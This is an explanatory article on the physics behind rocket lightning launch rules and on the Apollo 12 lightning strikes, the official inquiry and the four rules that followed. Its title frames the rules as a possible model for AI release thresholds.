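# Lightning launch rules for rockets, from Apollo 12 to today, and what they suggest for AI release thresholds

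## How a rocket sets off lightning, and what a launch rule is

Lightning launch commit criteria are written weather rules, all of which must be met before a rocket may lift off. They keep the rocket from flying into lightning and, more often, from triggering it. The United States applies them at its government launch ranges, including Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies a closely related set at commercial spaceports. NASA wrote its first rules against rocket-triggered lightning after two discharges hit Apollo 12 in 1969. The rules became stricter after the loss of an Atlas-Centaur rocket in 1987, and some of them later became looser when measurements around clouds showed that they were stricter than the hazard required. That history makes them a possible model for AI release thresholds, which are conditions, set in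 advance, for whether a developer may deploy an AI model or with which safeguards.

### The rules in a countdown

Launch commit criteria, which include the lightning rules, are conditions fixed in advance that a launch must meet before liftoff. The 45th Weather Squadron, the military unit that handles launch weather at Cape Canaveral, counts ten lightning rules and evaluates them for every launch, whatever the rocket or mission. Other weather limits, such as wind shear at altitude, depend on the customer, and the launch company makes the decision on those. The lightning rules allow less discretion. According to Krider, Christian and colleagues (2006), in *Natural and triggered lightning launch commit criteria*, a single listed hazard over or near the site is enough to hold the launch. If the hazard outlasts the time available, the team scrubs the launch, or calls off the attempt for the day.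 In 1999 Jacobs, Hinson and colleagues reported that weather of all kinds delayed or scrubbed a third of countdowns at the Cape.

The launch team bears the burden of proof. *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2016) explains the rules on behalf of the Lightning Advisory Panel, the outside experts in atmospheric electricity who advise on them. The team needs "clear and convincing evidence" that no rule is violated, and if the data are too thin to show this, it cannot launch. For example, a site that cannot detect lightning has to treat the rule about nearby lightning as violated. The panel calls this approach "Prove It's Safe" and contrasts it with "Prove It's Dangerous", under which missing data would count in favour of launching.

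The team must also check all the rules together, because some depend on others. For example, the rule for the cloud sheet that spreads from a storm's top is fairly permissive, and it is safe only because a separate rule keeps the rocket away from the storm itself.

Lightning hits a commercial aircraft about once every 3,000 flight hours and usually does little harm, because the FAA requires airliners to withstand it and most have had aluminium skins that carry the current around the outside. Such protection is too heavy and expensive for most spacecraft, so they have to avoid lightning instead.

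### How a cloud fills with charge

Natural lightning starts in a cloud on its own and hits a rocket only if the rocket crosses its path at the wrong moment. Triggered lightning would not have happened without the rocket and its exhaust plume in the electric field. It is by far the more common threat in flight. *Triggered Lightning Risk Assessment for Reusable Launch Vehicles at Four Regional Spaceports* (Walterscheid, Gelinas and colleagues, 2010), a study for the FAA, estimates that aircraft and spacecraft themselves initiate 80 to 90 percent or more of the strikes on them. Triggered lightning is also harder to predict, because it usually happens in clouds that are producing no lightning of their own.

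Such clouds still hold a great deal of charge, and most of it comes from ice. In a cloud colder than freezing, ice particles collide among supercooled droplets, which are still liquid below 0 °C. A collision leaves one particle positively charged and the other negatively charged. The heavier particles then fall away from the lighter ones, so positive and negative charge collect in different parts of the cloud. Walterscheid and colleagues place the peak of this process at around −10 °C, where ice and liquid water coexist.

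The separated charges create an electric field between them, which is the change in voltage with distance, measured in volts per metre (V/m) or kilovolts per metre (kV/m). A cloud can stay charged well after the collisions that charged it have stopped, because the air in it is a poor conductor. Clear air conducts electricity very slightly because it contains small ions, and cloudy air conducts even less because droplets and ice crystals capture those ions.

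A cloud can also hold charge without producing lightning. In an appendix to *Analysis of Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* (Godfrey, Mathews and McDivitt, 1970), the official inquiry into the 1969 strikes, three physicists at the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology reasoned from laboratory sparks that lightning might need about 1,000 kV/m to start naturally in a cloud. The strongest fields that aircraft and balloons had measured in electrified clouds were 300 to 400 kV/m. Whatever the exact figure for natural lightning, there is a wide range of weaker fields in which a cloud produces no lightning on its own but a large conductor, such as a rocket, is in danger.

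### How a long conductor concentrates the field

When a metal body is in an electric field, charges inside it move until they cancel the field in the metal. Positive charge collects at one end and negative charge at the other, and the field just outside those ends becomes much stronger than it was before. The effect is stronger for longer and thinner bodies. A rocket is a good conductor, and its hot exhaust may extend that conductor to several times the rocket's length.

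The 1970 inquiry made a quick estimate of the surrounding field needed for a rocket to set off lightning. Air at sea level breaks down, meaning that it begins to conduct, at about 3 million V/m, and the rocket raises the field at its nose by a factor of several hundred. If that factor is 300, the surrounding field needed is 10,000 V/m (10 kV/m), about a hundredth of what the physicists thought natural lightning might require.

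Their appendix works this out more carefully. It treats the rocket and plume as a prolate spheroid, roughly the shape of a stretched rugby ball, with half-length *c* and half-width *b*. The enhancement factor *K*, the field at the tip divided by the field far away, is then

K = 1 / {(n² − 1) × [(n/2) × ln((n + 1)/(n − 1)) − 1]}, where n = 1/√(1 − b²/c²).

For a long thin body this comes very close to something simpler:

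K ≈ (c/b)² / [ln(2c/b) − 1].

The Saturn V that carried Apollo 12 was a little over 100 m long, and its bright exhaust trailed four or five times as far. The physicists took 600 m as the total conducting length, so *c* is 300 m, and they set *b* at 5 m. The ratio is 60, its square is 3,600, the logarithm of 120 is about 4.8, and *K* comes to about 950. At 6,000 feet (1,800 m), near the height of the first strike, the air is thinner and they assumed breakdown at 2.4 million V/m. A surrounding field of only 2.5 kV/m would be enough to reach that at the tip. They ran the same calculation for other shapes:

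| Half-length c | Half-width b | Enhancement K | Surrounding field needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 1 m | 57 | 42 kV/m |
| 27 m | 0.5 m | 790 | 3 kV/m |
| 100 m | 5 m, with a sharper nose of 10 cm radius | 320 | 7.5 kV/m |
| 300 m | 5 m | 950 | 2.5 kV/m |

These numbers are sensitive to small details of shape. Without the sharper nose, the 100 m case would have a *K* of about 150 and would need twice the field. The second row is also somewhat suspect, because it implies that a thin body 54 m long is almost as likely to set off lightning as a Saturn V with 500 m of flame behind it.

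### From breakdown to a lightning strike

The trouble is that breakdown at the tip is only the beginning. Walterscheid and colleagues set out three conditions for a discharge that starts from a vehicle and travels:

1. The field in a small volume of air at the surface must reach about 3 million V/m. Free electrons then appear and the air glows faintly, an effect called corona.
2. The current in the corona must grow until streamers, thin filaments of ionised air, shoot outward and heat a short stem of air behind them. A leader, the hot conducting channel of a lightning discharge, forms there.
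3. The surrounding field must be strong enough, over a large enough volume, for the leader to keep growing once it has left the rocket.

Corona often stops at the first stage because the charge that a stationary point sheds into the air collects around it and weakens the field there, which cuts off the current. The 1970 appendix argues that a rocket moving faster than about 100 m/s lacks this protection because it outruns the charge it has shed, so its nose stays exposed to the full field.

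The last condition is usually the one that decides the matter, and researchers have studied it by making lightning on purpose. They fire a small rocket towards a charged cloud, trailing a wire connected to the ground. From a model of how leaders grow, the Russian physicists Bazelyan and Raizer derived the weakest surrounding field in which this works, in V/m, for a wire of length *H* in metres:

E₀ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁵ × H^(−3/5).

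Field measurements with such rockets agree reasonably well with the formula, and about equally well with a rival model. Walterscheid and colleagues chose the formula because it predicts lower triggering fields and is therefore more cautious. It gives triggering fields of about 23 kV/m for a 100 m wire, 12 kV/m for a 300 m wire, and 8 kV/m for a 600 m wire. A conductor in free flight divides the voltage between its two ends, so a 600 m rocket and plume may behave more like a 300 m grounded wire. Both 8 and 12 kV/m are close to the 1970 estimate of 10 kV/m. That agreement looks partly lucky, since the estimate was based on breakdown at the tip and ignored whether the leader would survive. The two methods disagree widely for the 54 m body in the table. Its tip reaches breakdown at 3 kV/m, but a leader from a wire of that length needs about 34 kV/m.

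Once a leader starts at one end of the rocket, another grows from the other end. They follow the field until they reach a region of opposite charge or the ground, and then a large current flows through the rocket. The cloud has to supply that current. According to the 1970 appendix, a charged sphere of cloud with a radius of 1 km and a field of 10 kV/m at its surface holds about 7 million joules, while a natural stroke takes 100 million or more. The energy grows with the cube of the radius, so a sphere three times as wide with the same surface field holds 27 times as much, enough for a natural stroke. A small pocket of strong field may therefore produce only corona.

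The rocket's own charge cannot power the strike. Godfrey and colleagues calculated that Apollo 12 could hold at most 10,000 joules of static electricity as it climbed, while the discharge that cameras recorded must have released at least 100 million. Charge on the vehicle can still lower the electric field needed to trigger lightning. Ice particles that hit a rocket's skin can also cause damaging sparks on its surface. This lesser hazard, called triboelectrification, has its own rule and became an issue for NASA's Ares I-X test flight in 2009.

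### Altitude and the length of the plume

Thin air breaks down more easily than dense air, so a rocket should need a weaker field to trigger lightning as it climbs. On that assumption, Walterscheid and colleagues estimate that a Titan IV, a large military rocket, would trigger lightning in a field of about 16 kV/m at the surface and about 5 kV/m at an altitude of 10 km. The Lightning Advisory Panel uses a figure of 3 kV/m for a large rocket at that altitude. Medium-sized aircraft, which are shorter and have no comparable plume, need around 45 kV/m at 4 to 5 km.

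The assumption about altitude may be wrong. A 2007 analysis by Bazelyan and others predicts that leaders need nearly the same field at any air pressure. If so, a rocket at 10 km is in less danger than estimated. No experiment had tested the prediction directly, and the panel kept the more cautious assumption.

The plume is harder to assess, and the physicists already had doubts about it in 1970. They thought that free electrons, which make a gas conduct well, would disappear from the exhaust about ten milliseconds after combustion. The remaining ions are attached to heavier particles and move slowly. By this reasoning, the conducting part of the plume might be quite short, but the 600 m figure included all of the visible flame.

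Later work suggests that the worry was misplaced, because the plume does not have to conduct well. Charge only has to rearrange itself in the exhaust before the flow carries it away. This takes a time of ε₀/λ, where ε₀ is a constant (8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre) and λ is the conductivity of the gas. If the gas takes a tenth of a second to reach a point behind the rocket, a conductivity of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ siemens per metre is enough there. That is very low, although it is about 10,000 times the conductivity of ordinary air near the ground. In a model of a small kerosene-fuelled engine, the exhaust was still tens of thousands of times more conductive than this 15 to 25 m behind the nozzle.

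Two older estimates reached similar values using different methods. One group fired small solid-fuel motors on an insulated stand, compared the voltages with a model of the plume, and got 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ siemens per metre. They got this value only after adjusting the model's chemistry, which had disagreed badly with the measurements. Another researcher calculated when a climbing rocket would lose electrical contact with the ground through its exhaust, and got values between 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 3 × 10⁻⁹.

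So the electrical length of a plume is probably greater than its visible length. Walterscheid and colleagues based their Titan IV figures on the visible length, and they warn that the figures are likely too high, which would make a launch look safer than it is. Any error from altitude would make the figures too low, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel. Smaller rockets almost certainly need stronger fields to trigger lightning and could in principle fly under looser rules, but because of this uncertainty nobody can yet say with confidence how much looser.

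### Measuring the field from the ground

A field mill measures the electric field. A grounded metal vane alternately covers and uncovers one or more sensing plates. When a plate is exposed, the field draws charge onto it, and when the vane covers it, the charge drains off. This produces an alternating current proportional to the field, from which the instrument derives the field's strength and sign. Because the earth is a conductor, the field at the ground is always vertical, so one mill gives one number. From that number you can tell which sign of charge dominates overhead, but not where the charge is or how much of it there is.

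The field measured at the ground can also be far lower than the field inside a cloud. A cloud contains both positive and negative charge, and at a distance their fields largely cancel. The charge aloft also induces an opposite charge in the ground, and the combined field falls off with the cube of the distance. Ions from the clear air around a cloud gather on its surface as a screening layer, which hides the charge inside. This screening is worst for long-lived layer clouds. Over land, grass, trees and buildings also give off corona in a strong field, and the charge they release holds the field near the ground to about 10 kV/m even under a thunderstorm. When William Winn of the National Center for Atmospheric Research sent small instrumented rockets into electrified clouds, they recorded up to 70 kV/m inside, while the field at the ground below never exceeded 10 kV/m.

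A high reading at the ground is therefore good evidence of danger, but a low reading is only weak evidence of safety. So the rules forbid a launch when readings near the flight path are high. Low readings can relax some of the other rules, but only if further conditions are met. Willett and colleagues also explain a provision that stops operators from picking favourable data. An operator who uses field mills to qualify for an exception may not switch them off, and may not launch when their readings are too high.

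An aircraft carrying several field mills can measure the electric field better, from inside or beside the cloud. This is expensive and technically difficult, partly because the aircraft becomes charged in flight and distorts the field. On launch day, teams mostly have to infer the field from the type of cloud and from radar.

### Radar and the types of cloud

Weather radar sends out pulses of radio energy and measures how much rain and ice reflect back. Reflectivity is given in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 dBZ means ten times the reflectivity. Large particles dominate the result because, for small drops, reflectivity rises with the sixth power of the diameter. Doubling the diameter of every drop multiplies reflectivity by 64, which adds 18 dBZ.

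Three values on this scale recur in Willett and colleagues' definitions. Zero dBZ matches the visible edge of an anvil cloud well, at least around Cape Canaveral. Anything above 18 dBZ counts as precipitation, and 30 dBZ as moderate precipitation. The last two values are historical conventions with no special electrical meaning. They come from the first two intensity levels on weather radars that the National Weather Service began to install in the late 1950s.

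The ice that charges a cloud also reflects radio waves, so although radar does not detect charge, a cloud with a very weak echo is unlikely to contain a strong field. The present rules therefore use the maximum radar reflectivity (MRR), the largest value in a defined box of air around the flight path. The radar antenna does not tilt all the way up, which leaves a cone directly above it unscanned, and a team must make sure that no relevant cloud is inside.

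The rules then sort clouds by how they acquired their charge and how long they are likely to keep it:

- **Cumulus clouds** grow upward from rising air and can become dangerous within minutes.
- **Anvil clouds** are the sheets that spread from the top of a thunderstorm or other convective cloud. They carry charge away from the storm's core, and they may stay attached to the storm or drift free.
- **Debris clouds** are what a decaying storm leaves behind, other than its anvil.
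- **Thick cloud layers** are more than 1.4 km (4,500 feet) from base to top. They may never produce lightning, but they can contain charge that screening layers hide from the ground.
- **Disturbed weather** means fronts, troughs and squall lines, which lift air over an area larger than any single cloud. Apollo 12 and the lost Atlas-Centaur both flew through it.

A separate rule covers smoke plumes. The rules are more lenient for clouds thin enough to see the sky or stars through clearly, because these clouds have too little particle surface to hold charge for long.

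The rules use cloud-top temperature because charging needs ice and supercooled water together. A cumulus cloud whose top is warmer than freezing is unlikely to electrify in this way. The danger grows as the top rises into colder air, so the rules require more distance. In the version that Walterscheid and colleagues reviewed, a rocket may not fly through the cloud once its top passes the −5 °C level, and must stay at least 5 nautical miles (9 km) away at −10 °C and 10 nautical miles away at −20 °C. The remains of a dying storm count as a cumulus cloud, with the longer distances, until their top sinks below the −10 °C level. After that, the milder debris rule applies.

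All these categories stand in for an electric field that nobody is measuring at the time. Most of the data behind the radar limits come from one part of Florida, and clouds elsewhere can behave differently. In anvils over the mountains of New Mexico, researchers found that screening layers at the cloud's edge could interact with the charge inside and strengthen the field, which had not been seen in the Florida anvils. The panel applies the same rules at other government ranges but says it cannot have the same statistical confidence in them there.

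## Apollo 12 in 1969: two strikes, an inquiry and four new rules

Apollo 12, the second mission to land people on the Moon, lifted off in the rain from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:22 a.m. on 14 November 1969. Its crew was Charles "Pete" Conrad, Richard Gordon and Alan Bean. According to NASA's *Apollo 12 Mission Report* (1970), no earlier Apollo spacecraft on a Saturn rocket had launched in bad weather.

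NASA had prepared for lightning that might hit a rocket on its pad. Arabian (1970) explained in *Aspects of the Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* that planners considered lightning in flight only when natural lightning was active near the launch site. Nobody in the Apollo programme had considered that the rocket itself might trigger a discharge.

### The weather that morning

Thunderstorms covered the launch area on the afternoon before the launch and ended early in the evening, and only light showers fell overnight. Soon after daybreak, radar showed a nearly solid line of rain along a cold front, and by launch time the front was passing over the space center. The band of rain was about 20 miles (32 km) wide. Cloud extended from about 1,000 feet (300 m) to above 20,000 feet, and the highest tops within 30 miles reached 23,000 feet (7,000 m). The freezing level was at 12,400 feet (3,800 m), so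 the upper part of the cloud was cold enough for ice particles, which can separate electric charge when they collide.

In the six hours before launch, nobody saw lightning or heard thunder, and instruments recorded no strokes. But the electric field at the ground showed disturbed weather. Eight stations around the launch site measured the field with a device that ionises the air beside a sensor and records the current that the field then drives. In the last 22 minutes before liftoff, the reading at one station swung from positive to negative, and the negative extreme was two and a half times as large as the positive one. Godfrey and colleagues, who led the official inquiry, later took this swing as a sign that charge was spread through the clouds in a complicated way.

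At liftoff, though, three of the eight stations read zero, and the first discharge came less than 40 seconds later. This clearly shows how little a low reading at the ground proves.

### A launch within the rules

No launch rule referred to the field readings. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, count one lightning rule before Apollo 12, which was to avoid flying through a cumulonimbus (thunderstorm cloud). Launch director Walter Kapryan described two rules at the briefing after the launch. His team would not launch into a thundercloud or with lightning in the weather system. Apollo 12 was allowed to launch under either account, and it also met the other weather limits. The lowest broken cloud was at 240 m, above the 150 m minimum, the wind at the ground was acceptable, and the rocket's design permitted a launch in rain.

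Even so, Kapryan was worried about lightning and considered holding the countdown. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, three reports persuaded him not to. The crew of an Air Force plane reported only mild turbulence and no sign of lightning within 32 km. President Nixon's plane had flown through the front without turbulence while bringing him to watch the launch. Two senior astronauts, Deke Slayton and Thomas Stafford, told Kapryan that the weather was satisfactory.

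Kapryan also had a reason not to wait. A pump that kept the rocket's liquid oxygen topped up had failed 82 minutes before the planned liftoff, leaving only the backup, and he saw the choice as launching then or scrubbing. Some newspapers later suggested that Nixon's presence had influenced him, which he denied. AmericaSpace's *‘SCE to Aux’* (2020) recounts that when Kapryan gave the go-ahead, Conrad replied that the Navy was always willing to support NASA's all-weather testing.

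Kapryan is hard to fault by the standards of the day, but nearly all of his evidence was about thunderstorms. A smooth flight through a front suggests that the cloud has no violent updraughts, and an absence of lightning means only that the cloud is not discharging on its own. Neither is much help in judging the risk to a Saturn V, which can trigger a strike in a far weaker field than natural lightning or an aircraft requires.

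Less than an hour after liftoff, the rain had stopped at the launch site and the sky was clearing. A hold of about an hour might well have avoided the incident, if the backup pump had kept working.

### Two discharges in sixteen seconds

The first discharge came 36.5 seconds after liftoff, when the rocket was at about 6,400 feet (1,950 m) and out of sight in the cloud. Four film cameras around the pad recorded lightning reaching the ground in two channels, one about 1,500 feet (460 m) from the launch tower and the other about 100 feet (30 m) from it. Steam and cloud partly hid the nearer one. Each channel stayed bright for about 50 milliseconds in the films.

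A television camera recorded the light for longer, over at least seven successive frames. Three New Mexico physicists concluded from this, in an appendix to the inquiry, that the rocket had carried a long, continuing current. They estimated that about 20 coulombs of charge passed through its structure in 0.12 seconds, roughly as much as a typical natural flash brings to the ground.

The second discharge came 52 seconds into the flight, at 14,400 feet (4,400 m), 2,000 feet above the freezing level. No camera recorded it. A ground receiver that detects radio noise from lightning was saturated at that moment, and the inquiry classed it as a discharge within the cloud.

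The vehicle's metal skin gave the current an easy path from end to end, and the inquiry reported no structural damage. The changing current caused trouble by inducing voltages in the wiring, and solid-state electronics were the most sensitive parts.

The first strike disconnected the spacecraft's three fuel cells, its main source of electricity. Each cell had a circuit meant to disconnect it if it delivered too much current. The circuit's switch was a silicon controlled rectifier, a semiconductor device that normally stays off until it receives a signal. It can also turn on without a signal if the voltage across it rises fast enough, at about 500 volts per microsecond, which lightning can easily cause. Godfrey and colleagues ruled out a real overload. Even a current of 300 amperes would have taken one to three seconds to trip the circuit, and the cells could not have supplied enough energy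 to trip it within milliseconds.

Two batteries meant for the return to Earth then had to carry the spacecraft's whole load of about 75 amperes. The supply dropped briefly to 18 or 19 volts before recovering to 23 or 24. The dip set off many warning lights and shut down the signal conditioning equipment, which prepares sensor readings for transmission. It probably also made the spacecraft's computer restart five times.

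The second strike disabled the spacecraft's guidance platform, an assembly of gyroscopes and accelerometers mounted inside pivoting rings called gimbals. The platform keeps a fixed orientation while the spacecraft turns around it. An electronic unit converts the gimbal angles into numbers for the computer. The discharge corrupted those numbers, and the computer read the middle gimbal as being at more than 85 degrees. Near 90 degrees, two of the gimbals line up and the platform can lose its reference, which is called gimbal lock. To prevent this, the computer automatically switched to a mode for roughly realigning the platform. With the switches set for launch, that mode was unstable, because each correction changed the angle the computer was trying to correct. The platform began to turn at about 35 degrees per second and lost its reference completely.

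So both serious failures came from safety functions that responded to false signals. The fuel cells and the platform were undamaged. The only permanent losses were nine sensors in the service module, the unit behind the crew's cabin. Five measured temperature, and four measured the propellant left for the small steering thrusters. As little as 100 volts could ruin some of their parts. The crew did not need the sensors to complete the mission.

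### Why the Saturn V kept flying

The crew did not have to abort, mainly because the Saturn V had its own guidance system, separate from the spacecraft's. The strike still briefly disturbed 109 of the rocket's 1,477 measurements at 36.5 seconds, and some of the bad data reached its computer. In one 40-millisecond cycle, the reading of the rocket's pitch angle jumped by 2.8 degrees. The program rejected any jump larger than 0.4 degrees, so the computer used the previous reading instead. Half a second later, two counters attached to the same accelerometer disagreed by 0.45 metres per second. The program chose the one closer to what the rocket's thrust and mass implied.

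The same kind of electrical disturbance gave false angles to both the rocket's computer and the spacecraft's. The rocket's computer rejected them as implausible, but the spacecraft's acted on them.

In Houston, the flight controllers' screens had filled with gibberish. John Aaron, the engineer responsible for the spacecraft's electrical system, remembered a similar pattern from a test about a year earlier. He concluded that the signal conditioning equipment had gone offline and asked that the crew switch it from normal to auxiliary. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, Bean remembered that the seldom-used switch was on his panel and moved it. Aaron had good data again within seconds, and Bean then reconnected the fuel cells by hand. Soon after the second stage ignited, Conrad told Houston that lightning might have hit them, according to the transcript in *Astronomy*.

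Aaron was frank about how much of this was chance. In a 2000 interview quoted in AccuWeather's *How the weather almost spelled disaster for Apollo 12*, he said he had not understood exactly what had happened, but had recognised a pattern and knew how to get out of it. He thought no other controller in his job had seen that pattern. The crew also had no procedure for this. Live Science's *Lightning Strikes Almost Killed the Apollo 12 Mission* reports that Philip Krider, an atmospheric physicist who worked on the incident in 1969, recalled fifty years later that the crew had never practised for an electrical failure on this scale.

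The crew had to wait until they were in orbit to fix the platform. According to *Highlights of the Apollo 12 Mission* (Felleman, 1969), a memo from the MIT laboratory that supported the guidance system, the laboratory advised them to switch the platform off for three minutes and then turn it back on. They did this as soon as they reached orbit, realigned the platform from scratch, and confirmed on their second pass over the night side of the Earth that the alignment had held.

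The crew and Mission Control had little time for all this, just over one and a half orbits before the engine burn for the Moon, according to *Day 1, part 2* by Woods, Kemppanen and Waugh. They could not check the lunar module in that time, and its instruments had been switched off during launch, so nobody had any record of what the strikes might have done to it. Engineers expected no damage because it was inside a protective housing, and the crew found none when they checked it on the way to the Moon.

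### Was it lightning at all?

At first NASA did not think lightning had struck the rocket. An hour after liftoff, reporters asked Kapryan about spectators who had seen lightning. "I think we're pretty certain that it was not lightning," he replied, and argued that a real strike would have done severe damage. Photographs and data from the rocket soon proved the spectators right, but it was still possible that the rocket had charged itself with static electricity as it climbed and then discharged to the ground. On 5 December, Felleman's memo still gave static discharge as the cause.

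That month the American Geophysical Union held a special meeting in San Francisco about the incident. Three NASA centres ran the inquiry jointly. They thanked 23 scientists for their help at the meeting and published their findings in early 1970. The inquiry tested the static explanation by comparing two amounts of energy.

One was the energy the discharge released. In the photographs, the channels looked like natural lightning and were about as bright. Instruments 8 and 11 miles (13 and 18 km) away also recorded signals like those of natural lightning, which releases between 100,000 and 1 million joules per metre of channel. A channel from the rocket to the ground was at least 1,950 m long, which gives about 200 million joules at the low end. The inquiry used the more cautious figure of at least 100 million joules.

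The other was the most energy that static charge on the vehicle could have held. For a conductor with charge *Q* and capacitance *C*, the stored energy is

W = Q² / (2C).

Godfrey and colleagues treated the rocket and its exhaust as an ellipsoid 1,900 feet (580 m) long and 50 feet (15 m) wide, which has a capacitance of about 10⁻⁸ farads. The charge on it cannot grow without limit. Once the field at its surface reaches about 2 million V/m, corona carries charge away as fast as it builds up. This limits *Q* to about 0.01 coulombs. Putting in the numbers,

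W = (0.01)² / (2 × 10⁻⁸) = 5,000 joules,

and the inquiry stated the limit as 10,000. That is one ten-thousandth of the energy in the discharge. To reach 100 million joules, the vehicle would have needed about 1.4 coulombs, which is 140 times the charge at which it would already have been leaking.

Nobody knew how much of the exhaust conducted electricity, but the stored energy was below the inquiry's limit for both a long and a short conductor. In their appendix, the physicists repeated the calculation and got 3,200 joules for a conductor 600 m long and 7,500 joules for one 200 m long. The shorter conductor stores more energy because it holds the same maximum charge on a smaller capacitance.

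The figure for the discharge is the less certain of the two, because nobody measured its energy directly. It is based on the assumption that a discharge that looked and registered like ordinary lightning released as much energy. Even if the figure were a thousand times too high, static charge would still be insufficient, so the energy came from the clouds. Strictly, this argument covers only the first discharge, since no one photographed the second, but there is no reason to think the second had a different cause.

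The inquiry concluded that the vehicle had "most probably" triggered both discharges. Natural lightning would have been a remarkable coincidence, since observers recorded no other lightning for about six hours before or after the launch, yet there were two discharges in sixteen seconds, both involving the rocket. Lightning had also been triggered before. A researcher named Newman had set it off at sea with small wire-trailing rockets, and in Chesapeake Bay, lightning from the cloud above had struck a column of water about 240 feet (73 m) high thrown up by a Navy depth-charge test.

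### Avoiding the weather instead of changing the rocket

NASA chose to keep the vehicle out of electrified clouds instead of changing the flight hardware to make it more resistant to lightning.

The decision depended on whether another strike might do something worse. Investigators worried most about the explosive charges that separated stages and deployed equipment, and about the automatic abort system. A false signal in either could have killed the crew. The abort system in the rocket looked safe because it acted only when two of three independent circuits agree, and only after a delay of 30 milliseconds, far longer than a typical lightning transient.

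To assess whether lightning could set off the explosives, engineers analysed the circuit they thought most exposed, which ran just under the skin of the escape tower at the top of the vehicle. They calculated that lightning would deliver about 25 watts to the igniter for 10 microseconds. Tests had applied 1,225 watts, nearly 50 times as much, for the same time without setting off an igniter. The inquiry described its assumptions as very conservative.

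The calculation looks less conservative on inspection. It assumes a current that rises by 10,000 amperes in a microsecond, which the physicists' appendix gives as roughly the average for a stroke to the ground. It then reduces the effect tenfold because the current spreads around the skin, tenfold again because the cables are shielded, and tenfold again because the wires are twisted together. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, the igniter would have received about 2,500 watts if any one of those reductions had failed completely, which is twice what the tests had covered. The finding that the explosives were "reasonably safe" therefore depended a good deal on round-number estimates, although the igniter might not have fired even at that power and other safeguards were in place.

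Lightning had already upset the electronics, but the inquiry judged that engineers could make no practical change to the spacecraft to protect them further. The three physicists' appendix, written as advice to the Navy on firing missiles from ships and submarines, called it "mandatory" after Apollo 12 to make the electronics of guidance systems immune to lightning. NASA later addressed design in its *Atmospheric Electricity Criteria Guidelines for Use in Space Vehicle Development*, which it produced because of the incident for engineers working on space vehicles. For the remaining Apollo flights, however, the spacecraft would stay vulnerable, and NASA would have to rely on the launch rules to protect it.

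NASA made one change to the flight software. From Apollo 13 on, the spacecraft's computer would not enter the rough-alignment mode during launch. It would still show the crew a warning of gimbal lock, whether real or false, but would take no action. The change removed nothing the crew needed, because nobody needed to realign the platform on the way up. It also dealt with the specific fault that had made the platform tumble. The inquiry mentioned that further software protection was under study for Apollo 14.

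Technicians would ground some cable shields at the pad and give the launch director live displays of lightning strikes on the tower. These changes helped mainly while the rocket was still on the pad. The inquiry planned no new instrument for checking whether the air above was safe to fly through, although a review of the existing warning system was under way.

### The four rules

The inquiry ended with four launch rules:

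1. Do not launch through a cumulonimbus cloud, within 5 miles (8 km) of a thunderstorm cloud, or within 3 miles (5 km) of its anvil.
2. Do not launch through the clouds of a cold front or squall line if they extend above 10,000 feet (3,000 m).
3. Do not launch through middle-level cloud layers that are 6,000 feet (1,800 m) or more thick and contain the freezing level.
4. Do not launch through cumulus clouds with tops at 10,000 feet or higher.

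The ban on flying through thunderstorms already existed. The main advance in 1970 was to add rules for clouds that may never produce lightning. The rule on fronts and the rule on cumulus would each have stopped the launch of Apollo 12, when clouds rose to more than twice the permitted height.

Observations reasonably supported the choice of cloud types. Instruments on aircraft and balloons had found strong electric fields in electrified clouds. Observers had seen lightning leave an anvil and travel to the ground outside the cloud, which is a good reason to stay some distance away. For fronts, the inquiry had an older study of atmospheric electricity in disturbed weather and the Apollo 12 strikes. Showers that drift in from the sea at Cape Kennedy come from cumulus clouds 10,000 to 25,000 feet tall, and the inquiry also reported high fields in those.

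Godfrey and colleagues give no calculation for the 5-mile and 3-mile figures. The 10,000-foot limit has some physical basis, because a cloud that stays below the freezing level should contain little or no ice. On launch day, a cloud with its top at 10,000 feet would have been 2,400 feet below the freezing level. But the limit doesn't account for changes in the freezing level with the season and the weather.

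The 6,000-foot limit for layered clouds is the weakest of the numbers. The physicists wrote that nobody could yet say how thin a cloud could be and still be dangerous, and that they "might guess" at a minimal hazard below 6,000 to 8,000 feet. The rule used the more cautious figure, but even that may have been too high. Their appendix mentions fields above 2 kV/m in clouds only several thousand feet thick, and they calculated that air would break down at the Saturn V's nose in a field of 2.5 kV/m. The present rules treat a cloud layer as thick from 4,500 feet.

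Measurement could have replaced some of the guessing. The physicists recommended that, whenever possible, an aircraft or a small instrumented rocket should probe any cloud thicker than 5,000 feet before a launch. They also wanted a research programme to find out how the electric field depends on cloud thickness. The four rules required neither. Under them, the launch team had to identify the type of cloud and estimate its height, thickness and distance, which it could do with radar, aircraft reports and forecasters. This allowed NASA to adopt the rules within months of the strikes, and it probably could not have had better numbers by then. But a team following the rules still did not know how strong the field was, and only later research flights would show where the limits were stricter than necessary.

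### What the rules were expected to cost

Every added rule forbids some launches that would have been safe. To find out how many, the inquiry used past weather records for Cape Kennedy to work out how often the weather would have ruled out a launch at each hour of the day and in each part of the year.

The analysis started from the existing ground wind limit of about 28 knots and added conditions one at a time. A ban on launching in a thunderstorm made a difference mainly in summer. A further ban on launching in rain raised the chance of a delay by two to four percent. The analysts also considered low cumulus cloud, even without rain, as a sign of electrical activity. Because a launch could wait for better weather, the chance of missing a three-hour window was about half the chance of bad weather at any one moment. The inquiry concluded that the new rules would reduce the probability of meeting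 a launch window by "a few percent".

The analysis behind this figure used rain and a low ceiling of cumulus cloud as signs of electrification, whereas the four rules refer to cloud tops, thickness and distance. The analysis could therefore be stricter or looser than the rules. It counted a shower from a shallow cloud as a delay, although the rules might allow a launch through it. It did not count a thunderstorm 4 miles away as a thunderstorm unless the storm also brought cloud cover and rain to the weather station, although the rules would forbid the launch.

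The average also doesn't show a large seasonal difference. NASA expected the chance of a delay on a February afternoon to rise from 10 to 18 percent, and the chance of a scrub in summer to rise from 3 to 18 percent. For most three-hour windows, the chance of acceptable weather would still be above 90 percent. "A few percent" was therefore a fair description for a mission that could wait a few hours, but much too low for one that had to launch at an exact minute on a summer afternoon.

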